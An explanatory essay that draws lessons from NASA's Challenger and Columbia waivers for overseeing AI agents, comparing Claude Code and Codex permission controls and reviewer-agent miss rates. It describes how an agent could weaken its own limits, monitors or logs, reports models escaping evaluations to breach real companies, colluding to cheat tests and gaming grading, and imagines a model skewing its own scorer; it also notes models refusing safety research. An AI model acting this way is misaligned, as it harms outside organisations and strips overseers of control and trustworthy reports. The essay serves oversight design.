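The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint.

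The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had formally recognised a serious problem with the seals seven months before the accident. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had burned 0.171 inches into it, against a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches. The secondary ring had held but was also damaged.

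Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and a committee there placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle. Under Marshall's own definition, a constraint stood until staff had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it wouldn't occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and then for Challenger's final flight.

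He did have grounds. Staff checked the seals with pressurised gas, and he believed that the putty in the joint could hide a ring that wasn't sealing at the old pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, and that doubling the pressure to 200 would expose the fault. This was reasonable, but later flights gave reason to doubt that the higher pressure had solved the problem. Gas damaged nozzle rings again in October and November 1985, and in November some of it got past a ring. Nobody mentioned the October damage at the top-level readiness review for the November flight.

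The approver was the weakest point when measured against the conditions for an emergency override. Mulloy had helped impose the constraint, he alone could waive it, and he was responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. He also read the rule loosely, telling the commission that a constraint meant "we have to address the observations" at the readiness review, which is much less than resolving the problem.

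Each waiver covered only one flight, but the same person could renew it indefinitely, so the limit did little. If the third waiver had automatically gone to someone more senior, that person would have had to ask why a temporary exception was becoming normal.

The record existed, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. The commission found that neither the shuttle programme's manager nor the senior official above him knew of the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness. Two entries in the problem report also wrongly listed the erosion problem as closed. The programme manager testified that the booster project hadn't classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion didn't trigger the reports that would have tracked it from flight to flight.

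These waivers are a serious problem for the argument that lawful exceptions prevent quiet rule-breaking. Mulloy used a lawful exception repeatedly, and his superiors still didn't know.

The waivers did not directly cause the accident, however. The constraint concerned the nozzle joint, and Challenger failed at a field joint, which connects two of the booster's segments. Marshall's report on field-joint erosion listed no such constraint, although one Marshall document described the nozzle constraint as covering all O-ring problems. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis of one joint had proved wrong, the similar analysis of the other should at least have been suspect. Enforcing the constraint would have delayed Challenger, but NASA might have fixed the nozzle joint and then launched with the same field joints.

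The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying with the O-rings colder than 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them after pressure from Marshall. In a chapter on NASA's "silent safety program", the commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

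### What the Columbia board recommended

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts aboard. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had gradually come to treat this as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in the first volume of its report (2003) that waivers had become routine. The shuttle had 4,222 components in the most critical categories, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

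The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which would have mattered for both the O-rings and the foam. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

The Columbia board wanted to take decisions about waivers away from everyone who would benefit from flying on time. This goes further than telling senior managers about each waiver, because senior managers also have launch dates to meet and might have approved the same waivers with better documentation.

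### Where the comparison with AI fails

Mulloy worked two levels below the official who chaired the final readiness review, so NASA could have improved matters just by passing the waivers upward. At an AI company, the person who accepts the risk is often already the chief executive. In that case, passing a decision upward means taking it to a board or a trust, so the Columbia board's remedy is more relevant than the Challenger commission's complaint about communication.

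NASA also had better evidence than AI companies do. Engineers could measure the damage to a burned O-ring, and an O-ring doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A failed evaluation may also show only that a model could help with something dangerous, not that anyone would use it that way. This makes it easier for an AI company to argue in good faith that a result doesn't matter, but also to deceive itself.

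Delay also has different consequences for an AI company than it had for NASA. Thiokol first suggested delaying Challenger's launch until noon or the afternoon. NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule, but no rival would have launched a less safe shuttle in the meantime. An AI company can argue that a long delay lets less careful developers take the lead. That argument has some force for a delay of a year, but very little for the week an independent person might need to read a waiver.

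Hindsight also makes waivers look more dangerous than they are, because investigators study the ones that came before disasters, while NASA flew safely with thousands of others. A waiver alone does not mean an accident is coming, at NASA or at an AI company.

The most practical difference is that the Columbia board could give its authority a large body of engineering standards to oversee, while AI companies are still working out their standards. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated research twice this year. If a company could amend a standard instead of seeking a waiver, an independent authority over waivers would have little to do, so it would also need some control over amendments.

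## Which permissions let an AI agent change its own limits

A coding agent could sometimes loosen its own restrictions by editing a text file, whereas a NASA manager had to sign each waiver. Whether the agent can do this depends on choices that its user and the user's employer make.

### Agent, user and administrator

At a company, three parties share control of a coding agent. The agent proposes actions and carries out those the scaffold permits. The user can oversee the agent by starting it, answering its permission prompts and deciding how often it must ask. The administrator can oversee the user by setting policy for everyone in the organisation.

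A user with a deadline would like fewer permission prompts than an administrator who would be held responsible for a leaked customer database. A freelancer working alone is both user and administrator, which is reasonable if they own the laptop and the code.

An agent usually runs under the user's account, so the operating system may treat its edits like the user's. If the user can change a limit with a text editor, the agent might be able to change it too, unless the scaffold or a sandbox prevents this.

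### How Claude Code decides on an action

Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If a user denies every command of a cloud-storage tool but allows the one that lists files, Claude Code still blocks the listing command. This can be inconvenient, but it means nobody can make an exception to a prohibition just by adding an allow rule elsewhere.

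The scaffold, not the model, enforces these rules, so even the user can't change the permission mode by asking the agent in the chat. Enforcing them outside the model matters because text that the agent reads can mislead the model.

The permission mode sets what happens when no rule matches. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, which differ in how they treat the agent's own settings folder:

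| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens if the agent tries to edit its settings folder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading files | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands | The user decides |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the classifier approves | The classifier decides if auto mode is available, otherwise the user |
| Auto | Everything that the classifier doesn't block | The classifier decides |
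| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | The edit goes through |

Planning sessions in which the user has made bypass mode available are an exception, because edits go through there as well.

On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, terminal sessions normally start in auto mode, while Enterprise plans start in Manual. For many users, another AI model, a classifier, is therefore the first to review an agent's edit to its own settings. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code also suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Otherwise, an approval the user gave months ago could keep many commands from reaching the classifier.

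The protected paths include the settings folder, the version-control folder, and the files that run whenever a terminal opens. Other programs follow the instructions in these files, so a change to one can have effects long after the agent has finished.

An allow rule in a settings file can't approve edits to protected paths in advance, so it can't give an agent standing permission to rewrite its own permissions. But a user who answers a single prompt hastily can still let the agent edit the settings folder for the rest of a session.

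Bypass mode keeps a few checks. Deny rules still block actions, and Claude Code still prompts the user when an ask rule applies or before running a command that would delete their home directory. A user can enter this mode only if they started the session with it enabled.

### Which settings file counts

Claude Code can find conflicting instructions in several places. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks them from highest to lowest:

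1. Managed settings from the administrator
2. Settings that the user passes on the command line for one session
3. The user's own settings for one project
4. The project's shared settings
5. The user's settings for all projects

If two sources set the same option, Claude Code generally uses the value from the source with higher precedence. But it combines permission rules from every source, and a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other. A user can therefore add to the administrator's prohibitions but can't remove them. For a few security options, Claude Code uses a user's stricter value instead of the administrator's looser one.

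Project files need extra caution, since strangers may have written them and the agent may edit them. In Claude Code, allow rules in a project's shared settings take effect only after the user agrees to trust the folder, while deny and ask rules apply immediately. Claude Code also now ignores a project file that sets bypass mode as the starting mode, although earlier versions did not.

When someone edits the permission rules, Claude Code applies most changes to the running session without a restart. This helps a user who wants to stop something immediately, but if the agent loosened a rule, that change would take effect just as fast.

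Administrators can deliver managed settings through Anthropic's console, device-management software or a file in a system folder. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others, without a warning. If a security team uses a file on every laptop to block bypass mode, and another team later sets a login method in the console, Claude Code would ordinarily stop applying the block, although nobody had decided to lift it. Administrators can find the problem with a status command, or configure Claude Code to merge the sources.

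New policies also take time to arrive. Claude Code checks the console every hour and device-management policies every 30 minutes. Some changes from the console, such as a new script that runs when the agent acts, usually wait until the developer accepts them. Asking for approval is reasonable because the script runs on the developer's machine, but it also lets the developer delay part of a policy meant to oversee them.

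Managed settings also protect deny rules from mods, which are add-ons that users can install. By default, a mod can't override a deny rule on a machine with managed settings or a company login. On a machine with neither, a mod can approve an action that a deny rule blocks, so a lone developer's deny rules are only as reliable as the mods they install.

### How Codex decides on an action

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two main controls. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe them as what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The sandbox mode controls what it can touch:

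- "Read-only" lets the agent inspect files without editing them.
- "Workspace-write" lets it edit files in the project folder.
- "Danger-full-access" removes the sandbox.

The approval policy controls when Codex must ask for approval. Under "untrusted", it asks before running anything except reads known to be safe. Under "on-request", it asks when an action would go beyond the sandbox, and under "never", it doesn't ask at all.

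For a project under version control, Codex recommends workspace-write with on-request approvals, and it keeps network access off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's settings folder inside the project, including everything in it, is read-only. The operating system enforces the sandbox on commands that Codex runs. Claude Code has an optional sandbox of this kind for shell commands. Anthropic recommends it where a restriction must hold, because a rule that matches a command's text is not a security boundary.

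Turning off approval prompts has different effects in Codex and Claude Code. If a Codex user chooses "never" but keeps the workspace-write sandbox, the project's settings folder stays read-only, and the agent can't ask for an exception. In Claude Code, bypass mode removes both the prompts and the protection of the settings folder. Codex users can also remove both, but OpenAI marks that combination "not recommended".

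OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two kinds of policy that administrators can set for Codex, requirements and managed defaults. Users can't override a requirement. If a user's setting conflicts with one, Codex substitutes a permitted value and notifies the user. A managed default is a starting value that users can change during a session and that Codex restores at the next launch. An administrator who needs everyone to stay in the sandbox should therefore make it a requirement.

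The command rules that administrators set in Codex's requirements can forbid a command or make Codex ask before running it, but they can't allow one. Codex combines these rules with the user's and applies the strictest. As in Claude Code, adding a restriction is easier than removing one.

Requirements that come from OpenAI's servers can fail open. Codex first looks for a valid saved copy and otherwise tries to download one. If the download fails, Codex starts without those requirements. If 1,000 developers each start Codex five times a day, and one start in 10,000 has neither a saved copy nor a working download, the company would have a session without its cloud requirements about once every two days. Requirements that the company had installed on the laptops would still apply, so it makes sense to put the most important ones there.

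### An agent proposes to edit its own permission file

Suppose a team uses Claude Code to maintain a website. The project's shared settings contain an ask rule that requires a person's confirmation before the agent publishes anything. A user tells the agent to make publishing smoother, and the agent proposes deleting the rule. It may simply have taken the instruction literally.

In Manual mode, Claude Code shows the user the proposed edit, and the user can refuse. If the user had already approved all edits to the settings folder for that session, the edit would go through without another prompt. A deny rule covering the folder, written by either the user or the administrator, would still stop it. Without such a rule, the edit would remove the confirmation requirement from the running session, and from teammates' sessions once they received the new file.

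In bypass mode, the edit goes through immediately. The user could have prevented it with a deny or ask rule for the settings folder, and the administrator could have done the same or blocked the mode. Once a session is running without them, the user can only interrupt the agent in time or repair the file later. Restoring an old version of the file is easy, but by then the agent may have published the website. The edit also outlasts the session, so the confirmation will still be missing after the user returns to Manual mode.

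Under managed settings, the result depends on the administrator's choices. Suppose the administrator has blocked bypass mode, put the publishing rule in the managed settings and made those settings the only source of permission rules. The agent can still propose an edit to the project file and the user can approve it, but the edit does not change permissions because Claude Code no longer reads permission rules from that file. Only somebody who controls the managed settings can remove the confirmation. If these settings are in a file on the laptop, this protection holds only if the user's account cannot change that file.

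Under the administrator's ask rule, the user still decides whether to allow each publication. If the administrator doesn't trust users with that decision either, the rule has to be a deny rule.

Codex handles a similar proposal mainly through its sandbox. In workspace-write mode, the agent can't edit the project's settings folder unless someone approves an action outside the sandbox. With full access, nothing in Codex stops the edit. An administrator can prevent this by leaving full access out of the permitted sandbox modes.

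### Limits, monitor, logs and switch

These cases suggest that, in general, four permissions let an agent weaken its own oversight. An agent with write access to its limits can change them. If it can rewrite the monitor's instructions, it can stop the monitor from reporting violations, even if the limits stay in place. If it can edit the logs, nobody can reliably review what it did. If it can switch these protections off, it hardly needs the other three permissions.

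An AI agent under oversight should not have write access to its limits, its monitor, the monitor's logs or the switch that turns them off. Withholding access is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to make changes, because an instruction works only if the agent follows it. The agent can still have read access to its limits, which can keep it from attempting actions that the scaffold will block.

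The same rule applies to a user whose employer oversees them. It also has to cover any agents that the agent starts, such as the ones that skipped the prompts on Anthropic's computing cluster. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier blocks such launches by default.

| Part of the check | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits | In most modes, a person or the classifier must approve the agent's edits to its settings; in bypass mode, edits go through. Users can't override managed rules. | The sandbox makes the project's settings read-only; full access removes this protection. Users can't override requirements that Codex has loaded. |
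| Monitor | In auto mode, the classifier blocks the agent from operating its own controls. Users can leave auto mode. | Users review requests by default. Administrators can require a reviewer agent and write part of its policy. |
| Logs | Transcripts are on the user's machine. In auto mode, the classifier blocks the agent from writing to them, but not from reading them. | The export of logs is off by default. OpenAI's example for administrators sets it as a managed default. |
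| Switch | The user must enable bypass mode when starting a session. Administrators can block it. | The user can choose full access. Administrators can rule it out. |

In their ordinary modes, both products mostly prevent the agent from changing its own limits. Codex does this more firmly in its default sandbox, since Claude Code usually relies on the user's or the classifier's judgment, which can be wrong. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Neither product satisfies the rule in its unrestricted modes. For users, neither satisfies it unless an administrator has configured it.

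The logs are the weakest part of both. A transcript stored on the user's machine is a poor record of the user's conduct. A company can improve on this by immediately copying each event to a server where neither the agent nor the user can alter it. The setting that controls the copying needs the same protection, and a default that users can change during a session doesn't provide it.

A strict version of the rule would make agents less convenient. Many users want an agent to configure its own tools, and it may know the format of the settings file better than they do. But the agent can write out the change and let the user apply it. This might take a minute, and it gives the user a chance to notice that a change they requested to make publishing smoother would remove a safeguard.

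### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes how the company restricts its employees' agents. OpenAI limits Codex to read-only or workspace-write mode, so employees can't choose full access. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees must sign in through the company's workspace, which makes their activity available in its compliance logs.

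OpenAI's rules let Codex run common harmless commands, such as those that display a proposed code change, outside the sandbox without approval. A reviewer agent can approve some other requests that cross the sandbox boundary, so the user doesn't have to.

The company also records what its employees ask Codex to do, although Codex leaves the text of prompts out of exported logs by default. When security software on a laptop flags something unusual, another AI agent examines the original request, the approvals and the results, then passes its analysis to the security team. This should help the team tell a mistake from an attack, since a record that a program deleted a file doesn't show what the user had asked for.

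This arrangement comes fairly close to the design rule. The sandbox restriction is a requirement, so neither the agent nor the employee should be able to lift it. OpenAI's published excerpts put the logging setting in the ordinary configuration file and don't establish whether an employee could turn it off. The compliance logs provide a second record, so turning it off would be less serious. This account comes entirely from OpenAI and covers employees' use of Codex, not the research environments where the company tests new models.

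### When agents left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious problem with those research environments: during an evaluation, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had intentionally reduced their safeguards for the evaluation. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion a week before OpenAI's disclosure, without knowing which model was responsible.

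OpenAI's staff had also missed an earlier warning. In the spring, a group of the company's models began working together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and employees didn't notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on July 23, found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and on July 27 it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the partner that had built the tests. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*). They differed in how they behaved once there was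 evidence that the targets were real. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found a fourth, older incident in August.

On August 5, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests, and Britain's AI safety lab also reported an escape (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). The problem was therefore not confined to one company's test setup.

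Anthropic's models didn't have to change a permission file to reach the internet, because the test environment already had a live connection. The design rule would not have prevented this on its own, because it keeps the overseen party from changing its limits, but somebody still has to set the right limits and check that they work. Anthropic did run the tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, which protected Anthropic and its customers but not the outside organisations.

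The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses for public releases, although they kept their safety training. Removing some safeguards can be reasonable in such a test, but monitoring for connections to real systems needn't interfere with the measurement, and it matters more when the other safeguards are off. OpenAI's experience supports this. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails around its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. It wasn't using those guardrails where its models had the fewest restrictions.

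Both companies have since tightened their procedures. OpenAI plans stronger network and access protections across its research systems, regular automated security tests, and better alerts and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It also plans to change how it trains and audits its models. Paganini reports that Anthropic tightened its controls on evaluations and monitoring. Anthropic approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible, rather than leaving them to Irregular. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports organisational changes and a temporary halt in training, though an AI system generated that summary.

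Network protections address the more basic failure, because they can stop an agent even when nobody is watching it. Better alerts would shorten the weeks or months before anyone noticed. Neither will work during the next test of a model with reduced safeguards if the people running the test can switch it off along with the other safeguards.

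## AI models that review their own actions or help run their own tests

A check may depend on the party being checked even if nobody can switch it off. In coding tools, a model from the same family as the agent now approves or denies many of the agent's actions. Inside AI companies, models also help build and repair the tests that staff use to evaluate them. A wrong approval lets one harmful action through, and somebody may notice the damage, but a flaw in a test can distort every decision that relies on it and may go unnoticed because the score looks reassuring.

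### How Auto-review works

Until April 2026, Codex users mostly chose between answering frequent permission prompts and giving the agent full access. OpenAI then added Auto-review, which sends the prompts to a reviewer agent, a second AI model that approves or denies requests in the user's place. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it works like this:

1. The main agent works inside its sandbox. Auto-review ignores anything the sandbox already allows.
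2. To do something outside the sandbox, such as contacting a blocked website, the agent asks for approval.
3. Codex sends the reviewer the request and a shortened record of the session. The record includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.
4. The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives a reason.
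5. After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for using a separate reviewer. OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval prompt as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run.

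A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. Users can also rewrite the reviewer's policy in their own settings file, unless an administrator has imposed one.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer approach after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 interruptions instead of 3. The ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings.

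### How often dangerous actions get through

Ordinary sessions at OpenAI contain too few dangerous actions for a good test, so Trębacz and colleagues relied largely on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, a type of dangerous action in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible.

In prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. Recall was 99.3% for attacks of this kind that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer's judgment that the cases it allowed weren't serious.

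If all seven denials in OpenAI's illustration were correct, and the reviewer catches about 90% of dangerous requests, it probably missed fewer than one dangerous request among the 10,000 actions (7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 7.8 in total, of which it caught 7). That would be a good result, but the estimate covers only requests to leave the sandbox, and real mistakes may be harder to recognise than synthetic ones.

OpenAI also warns that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues define scheming in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* as "knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective misaligned with its developer's intentions". A scheming model might make a harmful request look harmless, or it might act entirely inside the sandbox, where 93% of the actions in the illustration took place and the reviewer doesn't check them. Trębacz and colleagues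 recommend additional methods against scheming, including monitoring the model's written reasoning.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier for the same job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, first gave a yes-or-no answer. The classifier reasoned about an action only if the filter flagged it.

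The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Accepting more misses to avoid needless blocks may be sensible, since people abandon a tool that keeps stopping them, but Anthropic made that choice on its users' behalf. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

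Other tests of the two products gave very different results:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three kinds of attack | 0.7% |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
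| Auto mode | Commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
| Auto mode | 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The 81% comes from an outside test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the risky actions in that test were file edits that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Ambiguous cases are also the hardest, so 81% is no better than 5.7% as an estimate for ordinary work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to find weaknesses so that Anthropic could fix them. The miss rate on its attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never seen.

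The table can't show which company has the better reviewer, because the two reviewers faced different cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that used the same cases for both products. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

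The results favor Anthropic's reviewer mostly because the agents themselves differ. Without any reviewer, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, while OpenAI's Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

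### Why people stop reading permission prompts

A developer who has to approve dozens of harmless commands in a morning can save time by giving the agent full access, writing a rule that approves a broad class of commands in advance, or clicking "yes" without reading.

Users of AI coding agents commonly skip permission prompts or allow commands in advance. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing every shell command. Another 43% had rules allowing tools such as Python, which are nearly as broad because these tools can run almost any program. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

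Unread approvals are harder to measure. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because most requests are harmless and a perfectly attentive person would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewer agent, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99%. A more informative figure is that the same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may simply have more opinions about plans, but they evidently read some of what the agent shows them.

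In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex, as saying the deletions happened most often when full access was enabled and the sandbox and Auto-review were both off. The model had deleted the wrong folder by mistake.

### An imperfect reviewer or an inattentive person

Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, testers stopped 6 that auto mode had allowed, and about 110 got past both.

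The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much better evidence of fatigue than the overall approval rate, because the commands were dangerous throughout.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had little reason to be careful, since they weren't working on their own code and a lost database wouldn't have affected them. Developers protecting their own customers' records would probably catch more than 13.6%. But they would have to catch about 89% to match auto mode on these commands, and the decline during a session suggests that few people could sustain that rate for several hours.

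Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task. A model also graded the harm.

When a reviewer rarely interrupts, agents can work for longer and take more actions that could go wrong. In the experiment, people missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under human review. Longer sessions could narrow auto mode's advantage but would be unlikely to eliminate it for someone who otherwise clicks "yes" to everything.

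Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. A team can combine auto mode with human review by letting the classifier handle routine work and writing ask rules for the few actions that could ruin the business. Claude Code applies those rules before it consults the classifier, so a person sees the request even if the classifier would have allowed it.

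People who see only what a reviewer has blocked can't correct its other mistakes. With Auto-review, a user who gets 3 questions instead of 720 has time to think about each one, but never sees any dangerous request that the reviewer wrongly approves.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own test tools

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure", according to the model's system card, the February 2026 document that reports its tests. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

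Anthropic concluded that the risk was not significant because it considered models trained by its standard methods unlikely to have dangerous goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card, objects that Anthropic acknowledges the circularity without resolving it.

The objection weakens the second reason. If Opus 4.6 helped repair the tests and interpret the results, a clean result can't fully establish that the repairs were sound. The objection doesn't affect the first reason, which concerns how Anthropic trains its models rather than what the tests found. Anthropic also argued, in a separate report on sabotage risk, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment. If that was right, the model probably couldn't have corrupted the tests unnoticed either.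 Anthropic would have to show this again for each stronger model.

METR (2026), an outside organization, reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report. It also drew on its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete and on preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations. The model could hardly have affected these measurements and results by repairing Anthropic's tools.

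Anthropic's confidence looks less well founded now than in February, because its assessment had missed the January incident in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. Anthropic doesn't blame a hidden goal for such incidents, so they don't directly contradict the system card. But in a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it raised its rating of alignment risk because it was more uncertain after the incidents.

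A model can make its own test unreliable even if it has no hidden goal. Imagine that the scoring program for Heron, the invented model with a 60% limit on its biology test, keeps crashing on very long answers. Heron, working as a coding agent, fixes the crash by skipping those answers. If they were its best ones, its score might fall from 65% to 58%, and Heron would pass. An engineer in a hurry might notice only that the program no longer crashes. Developers can guard against this by keeping a set of answers that people have already graded and running the program on them after every repair. If the grades change, somebody has to explain why.

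Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complains that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. This somewhat overstates Claude's role in the final decision, which people made after a separate team had criticised the capabilities report. But even careful reviewers can be misled by the results in a report.

Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk (2025) already included a section on the basis for trusting automated evaluation and monitoring tools. Since then, the company has come to depend on its models much more. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's (2026) account of that month's Risk Report.

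Models have also begun to review safety documents. According to the blog Rentier Digital, Claude Mythos Preview audited the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 before publication, with access to Anthropic's internal Slack channels. Such a review can be useful even though the reviewer isn't independent. For example, Claude objected to the incident being left out of the August Risk Report, though Anthropic decided how to respond.

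Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the danger of models with the opportunity to manipulate "the evidence used to assess their safety". For companies whose models have crossed the threshold for automated research, it recommends "very high evidentiary standards" and a careful analysis of whether AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met this threshold. The standard is one of the policy's industry-wide recommendations, which the company says it can't commit to unilaterally, but its next Risk Report will show whether it follows the standard.

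### Testing whether models sabotage oversight

A more direct approach is to give a model a chance to sabotage a check and see what it does. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that misbehaviour by models doing safety research could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in simulations where each worked as a research assistant inside a frontier AI company.

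Nexairi Mentis, a website that summarised the study, reports that the institute found no confirmed sabotage but gave significant caveats about its methods. Two of the Claude models often refused to work on safety research, citing concerns such as being involved in their own training. A refusal does less harm than sabotage because the researchers can see it and reassign the work.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) similarly reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to, but in rare cases did try to game its grading during training.

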